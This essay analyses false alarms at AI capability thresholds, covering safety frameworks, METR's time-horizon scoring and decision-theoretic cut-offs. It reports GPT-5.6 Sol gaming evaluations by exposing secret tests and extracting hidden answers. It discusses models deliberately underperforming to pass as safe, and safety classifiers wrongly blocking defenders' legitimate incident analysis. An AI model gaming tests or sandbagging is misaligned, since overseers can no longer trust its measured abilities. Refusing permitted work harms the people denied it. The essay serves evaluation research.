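# False alarms at AI capability thresholds: what they cost and when they are worth accepting

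## How a test score sets off safeguards, and what counts as a false alarm

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new one for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems or doing AI research without people. Many have set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which they promise to add safeguards, restrict access or hold a model back. A false alarm occurs when a company or a government treats a model as having reached a threshold that it has not reached. The opposite error, a missed danger, occurs when a company releases a model as if it were below a threshold that it has reached. Both errors arise because nobody can measure a model's dangerous abilities directly.

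### Safety frameworks and their thresholds

A developer sets its thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy that also describes what the company will do when a model reaches one. Sixteen companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to define such thresholds. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that twelve had published a framework. They describe a good framework as centered on an if-then rule: if an indicator of danger passes a set level, the safeguards must meet a matching standard, and if the company cannot meet that standard, it pauses.

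In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds for now, with risk estimates helping to decide where to set them. Regulators can measure the computation used to train a model early and easily, and the EU's AI Act uses a line of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but computation is a poor guide to danger. Risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm, is what ultimately matters, and older industries do set limits on it. US aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. For AI, estimates of risk are still too unreliable to base decisions on. Capability tracks risk better than computation does, and testers can assess it more easily than risk itself. But using it adds a step at which error can enter, since the threshold is only a proxy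 for risk and a test may misjudge whether a model has reached it.

Frameworks are also less precise than the if-then rule suggests. All twelve companies scored below 25% when Stelling and colleagues graded how well each company defined the risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds depend on words like "severe" with no measurable condition, and most companies use phrases like "may consider" for drastic steps such as a pause. Outsiders will therefore often struggle to tell whether a company that announces a threshold has applied its own rule correctly.

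### From a score to a decision

The framework of Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, sets a threshold for AI research at the ability to compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. No test measures that ability, so a developer picks tasks that it hopes are good proxies, gives the model tools and instructions meant to bring out its best performance, and scores the results. People then judge what the scores imply about the threshold, and that judgement has become harder. In early February 2026, under an earlier version of its framework, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a lower threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. It concluded that the model had not, but added that ruling this out with confidence required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

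If the judgement goes the other way, the developer adds safeguards. Anthropic's October 2024 plans, which it described as non-binding, are a fair example for models that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they judge dangerous, would run while the model writes. Slower monitoring would look for misuse afterwards, and a response team would patch newly found ways around the safeguards. Vetted partners could get adjusted safeguards, a now-common arrangement known as trusted access. Anthropic also planned to let fewer people access the model's weights, the files a thief would need to run a copy. A developer that does not have all this ready when the test results arrive faces a delay.

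The test scores behind the judgement can be too high or too low. A score is too low when testing fails to draw out all a model can do, which is called under-elicitation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of software flaws. With better tools, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its own tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts, although it thought the risk of a large error was low.

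Upward bias is the reverse, a systematic error that makes a score higher than the ability it is meant to measure. It has four main sources:

- Test items leak into the training data, and the model recalls an answer that it could not have worked out.
- The model cheats, and the scorer counts the result as a success.
- The grading is lenient, so that work passes which a careful expert would send back.
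- The tasks are easier than the real thing.

The non-profit evaluator METR has documented the last two in its own work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents performed substantially worse when METR graded their work as a whole instead of by automatic checks, and that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of differences: the tasks involve no other agents to coordinate or compete with, few limits on resources, and little punishment for mistakes. He concludes that the figures are almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or threaten lives. His conclusion goes too far for a threshold decision, where even a biased score is some evidence, but his argument is a good reason not to read the figures literally.

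### A worked example: GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on one scoring rule. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs for it, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) corrected the misreading that the time horizon is how long a model can work alone. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

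To get the number, METR runs the model six times on each task in its suite, which METR (2026) enlarged in January from 170 to 228 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as the human time *t* rises. In a simple form the curve is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *h* is the time horizon (at *t* = *h* the chance is exactly one half) and β sets how steeply success drops off. With a shallow curve, small changes on the long tasks move *h* a great deal. Suppose β is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration. A model that succeeds on 45% of 16-hour tasks then has a horizon of about 11 hours, and one that succeeds on 80% of them has a horizon of 256 hours.

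GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. METR means by cheating that the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed information about the secret tests that would grade it; in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. What should a scorer do with such runs? METR (2026) tried three answers:

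| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop from the data | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is at least 23 times the lowest, although both come from the same runs of the same model. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work.

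METR declined to call any of the three estimates a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success biases the estimate upward, pushing it far past 16 hours, the point above which METR considers its task suite unreliable. Dropping the runs with cheating leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting those runs as failures is the most defensible rule, but it may give too low an estimate, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to complete it honestly. The rule also depends on METR catching the cheating, and METR notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can change how often a model cheats.

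The suite was also running out of hard tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that testers can put a ceiling on a model's ability only if it fails enough tasks. By early 2026 the best models failed too few, so METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR had measured human times for only five of the suite's 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still say in the update's title that AI research abilities "are getting harder to measure".

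METR nevertheless judged that Sol did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, the top level in the company's framework. It relied not on the time horizon but on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-run trend in AI progress. Both suggested that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but also that nobody should treat the exercise as formal oversight.

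### Four outcomes

Suppose now that a framework had set its threshold at a time horizon of 50 hours (no framework in fact uses this rule). Under METR's standard scoring Sol falls below the line, and under the other two it lands above. Whether the alarm goes off depends on the scoring rule, and whether the alarm is *true* depends on what Sol can actually do, which stays the same whatever the rule. Putting the two together gives four possible outcomes:

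| | Safeguards triggered | Safeguards not triggered |
|---|---|---|
| **Model has reached the threshold** | Correct alarm | Missed danger |
| **Model has not reached it** | False alarm | Correct clearance |

Upward bias in test scores leads developers to apply safeguards to more models, and under-elicitation leads them to apply safeguards to fewer. Neither changes whether a model has the dangerous capability. Developers know at once whether they applied safeguards, since they made that decision, but they may learn whether the model had the capability only much later or never.

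People use "false alarm" loosely for several things, including a wrong score. The 270-hour figure for Sol probably overstated its ability, but it led to no false alarm because METR did not act on it. An accurate score can also lead to a false alarm if the model passes every test but the real-world task requires something the tests left out.

A precaution that was reasonable when the developer took it is still a false alarm if the model later proves to be below the threshold. The term describes the outcome and does not imply that anyone decided badly. Many of the disputed alarms come from precautionary activation, in which a developer puts a threshold's safeguards in place because it cannot rule out that the model has reached that threshold, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. To show that such a decision was a mistake, a critic has to show that it was unreasonable given the evidence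 available at the time.

The last is a wrongly blocked request, such as when a safety classifier misclassifies a student's question about how a vaccine works as an attempt to make a pathogen. This error concerns a single request, and it can happen just as easily when the alarm about the model was correct. A developer can fix it by retraining the classifier while keeping the safeguards on, whereas the remedy for a false alarm about the model is to remove the safeguards.

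### Why "cannot rule out" makes some false alarms certain

A developer needs evidence of an ability to say that a model has reached a threshold, and evidence that the ability is absent to rule the threshold out. Tests are bad at showing absence. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test can set a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound, because better tools or further training might always draw out more, as they did with GPT-4 Turbo. Even the lower bound doesn't hold if the model stole the answers. "Cannot rule out" is thus a much weaker claim than "has reached". It can be true of a model that passed every dangerous-ability test, and also of one that failed most of them but whose testers doubt that they tried hard enough.

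A dispute of November 2026 falls between the two claims. METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also warned that its index covers easily checked tasks and might overstate the real gain, though it could also understate it. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, so the estimate is roughly at the threshold, with wide uncertainty on both sides, and it uses a different baseline period from the one in the framework. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders can hardly check this because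 Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports. The public figures seem enough to support "cannot rule out" but not "has reached".

A developer that acts on the weaker claim should expect false alarms. Suppose it activates safeguards whenever it estimates more than a 10% chance that a model has reached the threshold, and it estimates 20% for each of ten models in a row. If those estimates are accurate, eight of the ten alarms will be false on average. If the cases are also independent, the chance that all ten alarms are true is 0.2<sup>10</sup>, or about one in ten million. The developer could avoid false alarms entirely only by waiting until it was sure, but in this example it would then release about two dangerous models without the safeguards. Where to put the cut-off between those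 extremes depends on the losses from each kind of error. The break-even probability is meant to reflect this. It is the chance of danger above which activating safeguards leads to smaller losses on average than not activating them.

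## Decision theory: when a false alarm is worth its cost

To calculate the break-even probability, let *p* be the probability that a model has reached the threshold. *F* is the extra loss from a false alarm: how much worse things turn out if the developer activates safeguards on a model that did not need them than if it had left them off. *M* is the extra loss from a missed danger: how much worse things turn out if the developer leaves safeguards off a dangerous model than if it had activated them. A developer that activates safeguards loses *F* with probability 1 − *p*, and a developer that does not loses *M* with probability *p*. Activating gives the smaller average loss when

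$$(1-p)F < pM \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

Only the ratio of the cost of a false alarm (*F*) to the cost of a missed danger (*M*) matters, so any unit will do. If *F* is 1 and *M* is 99, the break-even probability is 1/100, or 1%. For example, among 1,000 models that each have a 1% chance of being dangerous, about ten are dangerous. Activating safeguards on all 1,000 leads to about 990 false alarms, which cost 990 in total. Activating them on none leads to about ten missed dangers at 99 each, which also cost 990. A developer facing these stakes should accept up to 99 false alarms for each real danger.

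The rule compares two ways of handling the same model, which is a stricter test than asking whether the model does more good than harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states the aim of making sure that the benefits of the company's models exceed their costs. A model could meet that aim by a wide margin and still have a greater net benefit with safeguards on.

Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, has made the same argument with the fable of the boy who cried wolf. If a wolf attack would cost the village 100 times as much as a wasted trip to the field, it is worth accepting 99 wasted trips to prevent one attack. Her figure of 100 corresponds to the 99 above because the villagers make the trip whether or not there is a wolf. If responding costs *F* either way and averts a harm *H*, then *M* is *H* − *F*, and the break-even probability is *F*/*H*, or 1/100 in her example.

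Grace argues that warnings are worth giving while the danger is still unlikely, so most good warnings will be about dangers that never occur. One such warning is therefore very little evidence about the person who gave it. People still call this crying wolf, though the boy in the fable lied and these warnings were honest. Grace would judge people on a long record of predictions, scored for accuracy. Developers make that hard by saying they "cannot rule out" a danger, which gives no probability to score.

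### What each error costs

Several different losses belong in *F*:

- Users wait longer for a useful model while the developer builds the safeguards.
- Once the model is out, its restrictions deprive some people of legitimate uses.
- The developer spends money on security, such as protecting the weights from theft.
- Staff who could work on other risks build and run the safeguards instead.
- Defenders, such as security teams that would use the model to find and fix flaws, go without it.

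*M* is the harm, done by people using the model or by the model itself, that the safeguards would have stopped. Part of it can be permanent, because a developer can switch off a model it hosts but nobody can recall weights that others have copied.

Several of the costs in *F* are losses of safety, so comparing *F* with *M* is not simply a matter of weighing lost sales against a catastrophe. The clearest example is that defenders can lose access to models they need. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) recounts that the response team tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The team finished the work, on more than 17,000 recorded events, with a model it ran itself. In that case the safeguards wrongly blocked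 individual requests, but a company that withholds a model altogether also leaves defenders unable to use it.

Anthropic's experience gives examples of how false alarms can affect staff and security. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) gives his own views on the company's framework, whose 2026 rewrite he led. Under the old version, Anthropic drew many teams with other priorities into making its models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions, and he is unsure whether this was worth the effort. A push to stop thieves from copying the weights concentrated on a few measures, and he worries that it led the company to neglect ordinary security, which protects against many more kinds of attack. He adds that staff who find a required measure unreasonable may follow its letter and ignore its purpose. Karnofsky has a stake in this because he was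 justifying a rewrite that dropped the company's promise to pause, but his examples are more believable because they describe flaws in a system he helped design.

Suppose the averted harm is still 100, and lost sales and lost use total 1. If the safety losses add another 4, the break-even probability rises from 1% to 5%, and the developer should accept 19 false alarms for each real danger instead of 99. But some of the spending lowers the net cost of a false alarm. Karnofsky thinks that Anthropic would not have reached its present resistance to jailbreaks without something like its framework. If the next model does reach the threshold, those safeguards will be ready, and the false alarm will mostly have made the developer spend the money earlier.

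The largest safety loss proposed for *F* is also the hardest to check. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports Anthropic's argument that if it slows down while others do not, less responsible companies may take the lead and Anthropic will lose its ability to do safety research. Any company can make this argument, and the size of the loss depends on how highly the company rates its own conduct. Williams and Freund agree that the problem of acting alone is real, but add that a company which believes this should be lobbying for regulation harder than Anthropic is.

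So far *F* and *M* have been losses to everyone, but the company making the decision bears much of *F*, while most of *M* falls on strangers. If it counts only 1% of an *M* of 99, its private break-even probability is 1/1.99, or about 50%. A company may also restrict a model for longer than the public interest requires because, as Commey points out, controlled access protects its subscription income and keeps users dependent on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that people will also differ over the thresholds that trigger audits, with some more willing to tolerate needless audits and others more willing to tolerate missed ones.

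A high *F* can also distort the estimate of *p*. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic admitted its old framework gave it a reason not to declare thresholds reached, because doing so would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause. The rule assumes that *F* does not influence the estimate of *p*. When the company that estimates *p* would also bear *F*, outsiders have reason to doubt the estimate, especially when it falls just below the threshold.

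### How much depends on M

*M* is a guess, and the answer moves with it:

| *M*, with *F* = 1 | Break-even probability | False alarms worth accepting per real danger |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 9 |
| 99 | 1% | 99 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 999 |

A developer that puts *p* at 20% should activate safeguards in every row, so it does not need to settle *M*. One that puts *p* at 2% should activate them only in the lower two rows. A disagreement about *M* therefore matters only if *p* lies between the two sides' break-even points.

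Choosing a row requires a good enough estimate of *M*, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) attempts one for cyberattacks. It multiplies the number of attacks in a year by the chance that each succeeds and the damage from each success, once with AI help and once without. The difference is the harm that AI adds. It starts from the worldwide damage from cybercrime without AI, about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It treats the $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the figures for what AI adds are their own judgements.

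Anterola and colleagues compare the result with California and New York laws, which define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. On their central figures, a developer could keep added harm below $1 billion a year only by cutting exposure to about 1.5% of what ordinary public access would allow, which implies that public access adds about $67 billion in harm a year. If only the $500 billion starting figure varies across its interval, the added harm ranges from about $13 billion to $133 billion, a tenfold difference equal to the gap between two rows of the table. The comparison is also loose because the California law counts damage from a single incident, while Anterola and colleagues add up damage over a year.

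Cyberattacks are an easier case than biological weapons, for which Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too thin to support any number. Anthropic's precautionary activation in May 2025 was a response to concern about help with chemical and biological weapons, so the company had to make that decision without a defensible *M*.

### When the worst cases decide

Averaging the possible values of *M* does not solve the problem, because the largest value dominates the average. If *M* is equally likely to be 9 or 999, its average is 504 and the break-even probability is about 0.2%, close to the answer for 999 alone. A bad enough worst case can therefore justify acting on almost any evidence. Someone who thinks a missed danger could be a million times worse than a false alarm should activate safeguards whenever *p* exceeds about one in a million. Tests cannot push an estimate that low, so the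 developer would have to restrict every model it makes. Philosophers discuss a similar problem called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger persuades someone to hand over a wallet by promising a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify the loss.

One reply is that *F* can include extreme outcomes too. If restricting a model slightly raises the chance that a reckless rival builds something worse, that small chance is also multiplied by the harm of a catastrophe. Anyone applying the rule must then compare two numbers that nobody can estimate, and their choice depends on which story they find more vivid.

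It is better to weigh each safeguard separately. If monitoring costs 0.1 and averts 40 of a possible harm of 100, it is worth having whenever the probability of that harm, *p*, exceeds 0.25%. If holding the model back entirely costs a further 20 and averts another 55, it is worth doing only when *p* exceeds 20/55, or about 36%. These numbers are invented, but in general weak evidence can justify low-cost measures without justifying expensive ones. A developer that lets one threshold trigger a whole package of safeguards gives up this flexibility.

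Another approach limits the share of cleared cases that turn out to be dangerous, so it doesn't require a value for *M*. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, tested this on automatic decisions such as whether to block a request. Their method takes the cautious action by default and clears cases only where that share stays under a set limit. Always taking the cautious action would meet any limit but would make the system unusable. When they took the scores at face value, the share exceeded the limit in about half of the settings. Using a statistical test on labelled examples reduced that to 7.8% of settings.

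The test needed between 250 and 1,051 labelled examples for each dataset. A developer can label that many requests, but not that many models. To show with 90% confidence that fewer than 1% of the models it clears are dangerous, a developer would need 230 cleared models, all confirmed harmless. The method therefore suits safety classifiers but offers little help with capability thresholds.

Insurers have studied where to set a cut-off to limit the worst outcomes rather than the average one. *Algorithmic Insurance* (Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, 2021) proves that the best cut-off still has the form *F*/(*F* + *M*), but with both costs taken from the worst scenarios, such as the worst 5%. The paper applies this to an AI system that reads 50,000 screening mammograms a year, using cost scenarios built from published malpractice and treatment figures. A missed cancer costs 10 times as much as a false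 positive on average, and 82 times as much in the worst scenarios, where malpractice payments are large.

The break-even probability falls from about 9% to 1.2%. The system then flags 15.9% of examinations instead of 0.8%, and catches 67% of cancers instead of 16%. About 3 in 100 of the women it flags have cancer. Choosing the cut-off by average loss would make losses in the worst scenarios 51% higher, but the lower cut-off costs more in an ordinary year because it leads to more follow-up examinations.

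More caution can also raise the cut-off or leave it unchanged. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki give the example of a hospital short of supplies, where false positives cause most of the harm. If the worst cases are like this, guarding against them raises the cut-off. The equivalent for an AI model would be a year in which attackers already have a comparable model and defenders need the restricted one. If a bad scenario makes both errors worse in the same proportion, the cut-off stays the same. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki's numbers do not carry over to AI developers, who make a handful of release decisions a year and have no claims history. But the mammogram example shows how far a cut-off can move when someone cares about bad years, even if average costs stay the same.

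### Repeated alarms

The figure of 99 false alarms for each real danger assumes that the ninety-ninth costs no more than the first. It could easily cost more, because by then rivals may have moved further ahead, customers may have left, or people may have stopped taking the warnings seriously. If each false alarm costs 10% more than the one before, 25 of them together cost about as much as one missed danger with an *M* of 99.

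Even a correct policy can produce a long run of false alarms by chance. If each model that triggers an alarm has a 1% chance of being dangerous, there is a 37% chance that 100 alarms in a row are all false. The developer would have borne the cost of 100 alarms with no visible benefit, and its investors and customers would find it hard to tell whether the policy was correct or foolish. Karnofsky similarly expects that if a company slowed down alone while the evidence was unclear, most people would see it as crying wolf.

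*F* also grows with the time it takes to discover a mistake. Karnofsky wrote that nine months after the May 2025 activation, and despite a large trial, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. If the alarm was false, each of those months added to *F*. However, a developer can lift safeguards when better evidence arrives, but it cannot take back a dangerous model that others have copied. This is a good reason to act first and investigate afterwards, though a weaker one if nobody has a duty to investigate, because a temporary precaution then becomes permanent by default.

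### What withholding a model prevents

Safeguards rarely prevent all the harm that a model could do. If the possible harm is 100 and safeguards cost 1, the break-even probability of danger is 1% only if they prevent all of it. If they prevent half, it is 2%, and if they prevent a tenth, it is 10%. Safeguards that prevent less than a hundredth are not worth their cost even when the danger is certain.

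One reason for a low share is that the people whom a developer wants to stop may get the same ability from someone else. Commey built a mathematical model of this problem for open-weight releases, in which anyone can download a model and run it. A company with a finished model that is useful for both attack and defence chooses among four policies:

- It keeps the model under controlled access.
- It gives selected defenders early access and then releases the weights to everyone.
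- It releases the weights at once with default safeguards.
- It releases the weights at once with minimal restrictions.

Sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders look for a substitute while the company holds back. They may develop one, steal one, or use a rival's or a foreign release. Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance of success per unit of time, with rate λ, so that the average wait is 1/λ years. With a discount rate ρ, which gives less weight to later years, the share of the attackers' access that withholding prevents is

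$$\frac{\rho}{\lambda+\rho}$$

Commey's illustrative values are 0.35 for ρ, 0.95 for attackers and 0.70 for defenders. With these values, withholding hurts defenders more, preventing 33% of their access and 27% of attackers'. The table applies the formula to other waiting times. The last column uses the earlier example of safeguards that cost 1 and a possible harm of 100, on the assumption that sophisticated attackers are the only threat and that harm is proportional to their access.

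| Attackers' average wait for a substitute | Share of their access that withholding prevents | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 64% | 1.6% |
| About 1 year (Commey's baseline) | 27% | 3.7% |
| 6 months | 15% | 6.7% |
| 3 months | 8% | 12.4% |

Rivals' releases can thus change the break-even probability severalfold even if the model itself stays the same. Commey cites tests from July 2026 in which the UK government's AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months in 2025. That would point to the lower half of the table, but Commey warns that the gap between release dates is not the time an attacker needs to obtain and use a substitute, which nobody has measured.

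Opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easy to get, have few substitutes, and Commey's baseline assumes that controlled access stops 96% of their misuse. When rivals release comparable models quickly, the case for withholding a model rests mostly on stopping this group. Early access gives defenders a head start only if they act before attackers find a substitute. With Commey's baseline values, the chance that they do so within a one-year window is about 70%. If defenders are slow and attackers find substitutes within three months on average, the chance drops to 11%.

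Commey then compared the four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. Controlled access was best in 25.3% of the combinations where attackers were slowest to find substitutes and 12.9% of those where they were fastest. Its share varied more with the amount of opportunistic misuse, from 2.5% to 38.2%.

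These percentages depend on the ranges chosen for the assumptions, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. When Commey narrowed or widened those ranges, the share for controlled access ranged from 7.7% to 32.3%. The benefits of release, which Commey assumed rather than measured, matter at least as much as the speed of substitution. The model also treats access as all or nothing and the groups' searches as independent, although a single leak could supply everyone at once. I would not use the model to choose a policy, but it shows what a company should have to estimate before claiming that withholding gains time.

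Discounting a model's danger because others will release similar models anyway also has a flaw. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that judging new models against earlier ones can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. If five companies have equally dangerous models, each can apply the expected-loss rule correctly and conclude that withholding its own would prevent almost nothing, so all five release. If a government or an agreement bound all five, the decision would have to account for the whole harm, and the break-even probability would fall back towards 1%.

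## Decision theory: should scores err high, or should the trigger be set lower?

Once a developer has a break-even probability, it still has to choose a score at which to act. If a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm, that score should lie well below the threshold. Outsiders can then see how much caution the developer has added and argue about it. Leaving the trigger at the threshold and using a test that reads too high would also make the developer act sooner, so an inflated score for a dangerous ability can look like a harmless or even useful mistake, but outsiders usually can't see how much caution it adds.

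### The case for letting scores err high

The argument starts from under-elicitation, which testers have no sure way to rule out. Misuse tests work only if the testers are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs, but perhaps not states with large budgets and specialists. A model that can do only some parts of a dangerous task may also learn the rest from material in a user's prompt. Scores on many benchmarks also keep rising gradually for the same underlying model as people get better at using it. All of these errors make the score too low, by an amount nobody knows at the time of the test.

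A model might also underperform on purpose. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that a model that can draw every distinction its evaluator draws can behave exactly like a model that lacks an ability, so a low score is reassuring only if the model cooperates. Trying harder to elicit the ability does not solve this, though a more discerning evaluator might. This is a theoretical result, not evidence that current models underperform on purpose.

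Rare harms raise a similar problem even when the model is honest. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that if testers can run only a limited number of trials, there is a rate of harm below which finding no harm is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. A model that gives dangerous help once in 10,000 attempts has a 97% chance of giving none in 300. Some important tests use far fewer attempts. In the simulated network attack that Anterola and colleagues use to compare models, most models had ten. Zero successes in ten attempts is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate of up to 31%.

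So the best-documented errors lower scores, and a score that is too low leads to the worse mistake, which makes an upward bias from another source look like a welcome correction. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies also have a reason to estimate low. A company about to delay a launch may find it easier to argue that its trigger is too strict than to dispute a high score that an outside evaluator has already published.

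### Counting the precaution twice

The argument goes wrong when the developer has already allowed for these errors in its trigger. Suppose a test has a threshold of 50 and a random error with a standard deviation of 4, so that about two thirds of scores fall within 4 points of the model's true ability. Suppose also that the prior is flat, meaning that before the test the developer thought every level of ability equally likely. After a score *s*, the developer's estimate of the true ability is a bell curve centred on *s*, and the probability that the model has reached the threshold is

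$$p = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{50 - s}{4}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the break-even probability is 1%, the developer should act once *p* exceeds 0.01, which happens when (50 − *s*)/4 falls below 2.326. The trigger is therefore a score of about 40.7. The 9.3 points between trigger and threshold are the precaution, and anyone who knows the test's error and the break-even probability can check them.

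Now suppose that scores are also inflated by 10 points without the developer's knowledge, perhaps because test items leaked into the training data. A model that would otherwise score 35 scores 45. The developer estimates that the model has about an 11% chance of having reached the threshold and activates the safeguards, but the real chance is about 1 in 10,000. The trigger already included a precaution, and the inflated score unintentionally added a second one.

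With the inflated test, the developer in effect acts on any model whose unbiased score would be above 30.7. The chance that a model at that level has reached 50 is about 1 in 1.4 million. Acting on so small a chance makes sense only if a missed danger is about 1.4 million times as bad as a false alarm. The developer thought it was using a ratio of 99, and nobody chose the larger ratio or had a chance to object to it.

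Defenders of high scores can rightly reply that a trigger of 40.7 is too high because it ignores under-elicitation, but the developer can account for that error openly. Suppose its testers believe that they under-elicit by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3. The combined errors have a standard deviation of 5 (the square root of 4² + 3²), so the trigger becomes 50 − 5 − 2.326 × 5, or about 33.4. That is close to where the hidden inflation put it, but this developer can raise its trigger again when better tools reduce under-elicitation, and it can show critics how it calculated the adjustment. If its test scores are also inflated by 10 points, it will act on models that would score 23.4 without the inflation.

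The trigger of 40.7 assumes a flat prior. Suppose instead that the trend across earlier models pointed to an ability of 38 for the new one, with a standard deviation of 4. The developer should then average the trend and the score, which raises the trigger to about 48.8. METR relied on a trend in this way when it cleared GPT-5.6 Sol. But a developer that trusts the trend this much will tend to dismiss a sudden jump, and Barnett and Thiergart warn that even a modest improvement in technique could cause one. A developer that trusts the trend less should use a trigger between 40.7 and 48.8.

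A single inflated score also cannot suit every safeguard, because safeguards need different amounts of caution. In the previous section's invented example, monitoring was worth having above a 0.25% chance of danger, and withholding the model only above about 36%. On this test, those probabilities correspond to unbiased scores of 38.8 and 48.6. A model with an unbiased score of 39 should get monitoring and nothing more. With the hidden 10 points added, it scores 49, and the developer withholds it although the chance that it has reached the threshold is 0.3%. The developer can avoid this by keeping the score unbiased and setting a separate trigger for each safeguard.

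Inflated scores can even cause people to miss dangers. If they learn that a test's scores tend to run 10 points high, they will start subtracting 10. Eventually a model's score of 45 will be accurate, and they will read it as 35 and release the model.

### Whether inflation and under-elicitation cancel out

Even if the errors that push scores up and those that push them down cancel on average, the developer has to decide about one model at a time. Suppose two models both score 42, one with a net inflation of 6 and the other with a net under-elicitation of 6, so the average error is zero. The chance that the first has reached 50 is about 1 in 4,300, and for the second it is 31%. Only the second should trigger safeguards, but the developer cannot tell from the score alone which model is which.

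If the net error averages zero but varies between models with a standard deviation of 6, the total error has a standard deviation of about 7.2, and the trigger falls from 40.7 to 33.2. Errors that cancel on average therefore justify more caution, because each score is less reliable than it looks.

There is also little reason to expect the average error to be zero. GPT-4 Turbo's score on a security benchmark rose from 5% to 100% with better tools, so the original score was far too low. Counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success made its score much too high. These errors have different causes and sizes, and they affect different tasks.

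Whether a score errs high or low can depend on what the testers measure. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, separates a model's hazardous knowledge, its resistance to harmful requests and the harmfulness of the answers it does give. Measuring only knowledge overstates the risk, because a model may refuse to share what it knows, while measuring only resistance understates it, because a model that refuses most requests may still give usable instructions on the few it answers. The knowledge score is an estimate of ability on a statistical scale and the resistance score is a rating by graders, so nobody can add the two to check whether their errors cancel. A developer would do better to estimate each error separately, for example by rerunning a test with better tools to see how far the score rises, and by removing cheating runs to see how far it falls.

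### Inductive risk

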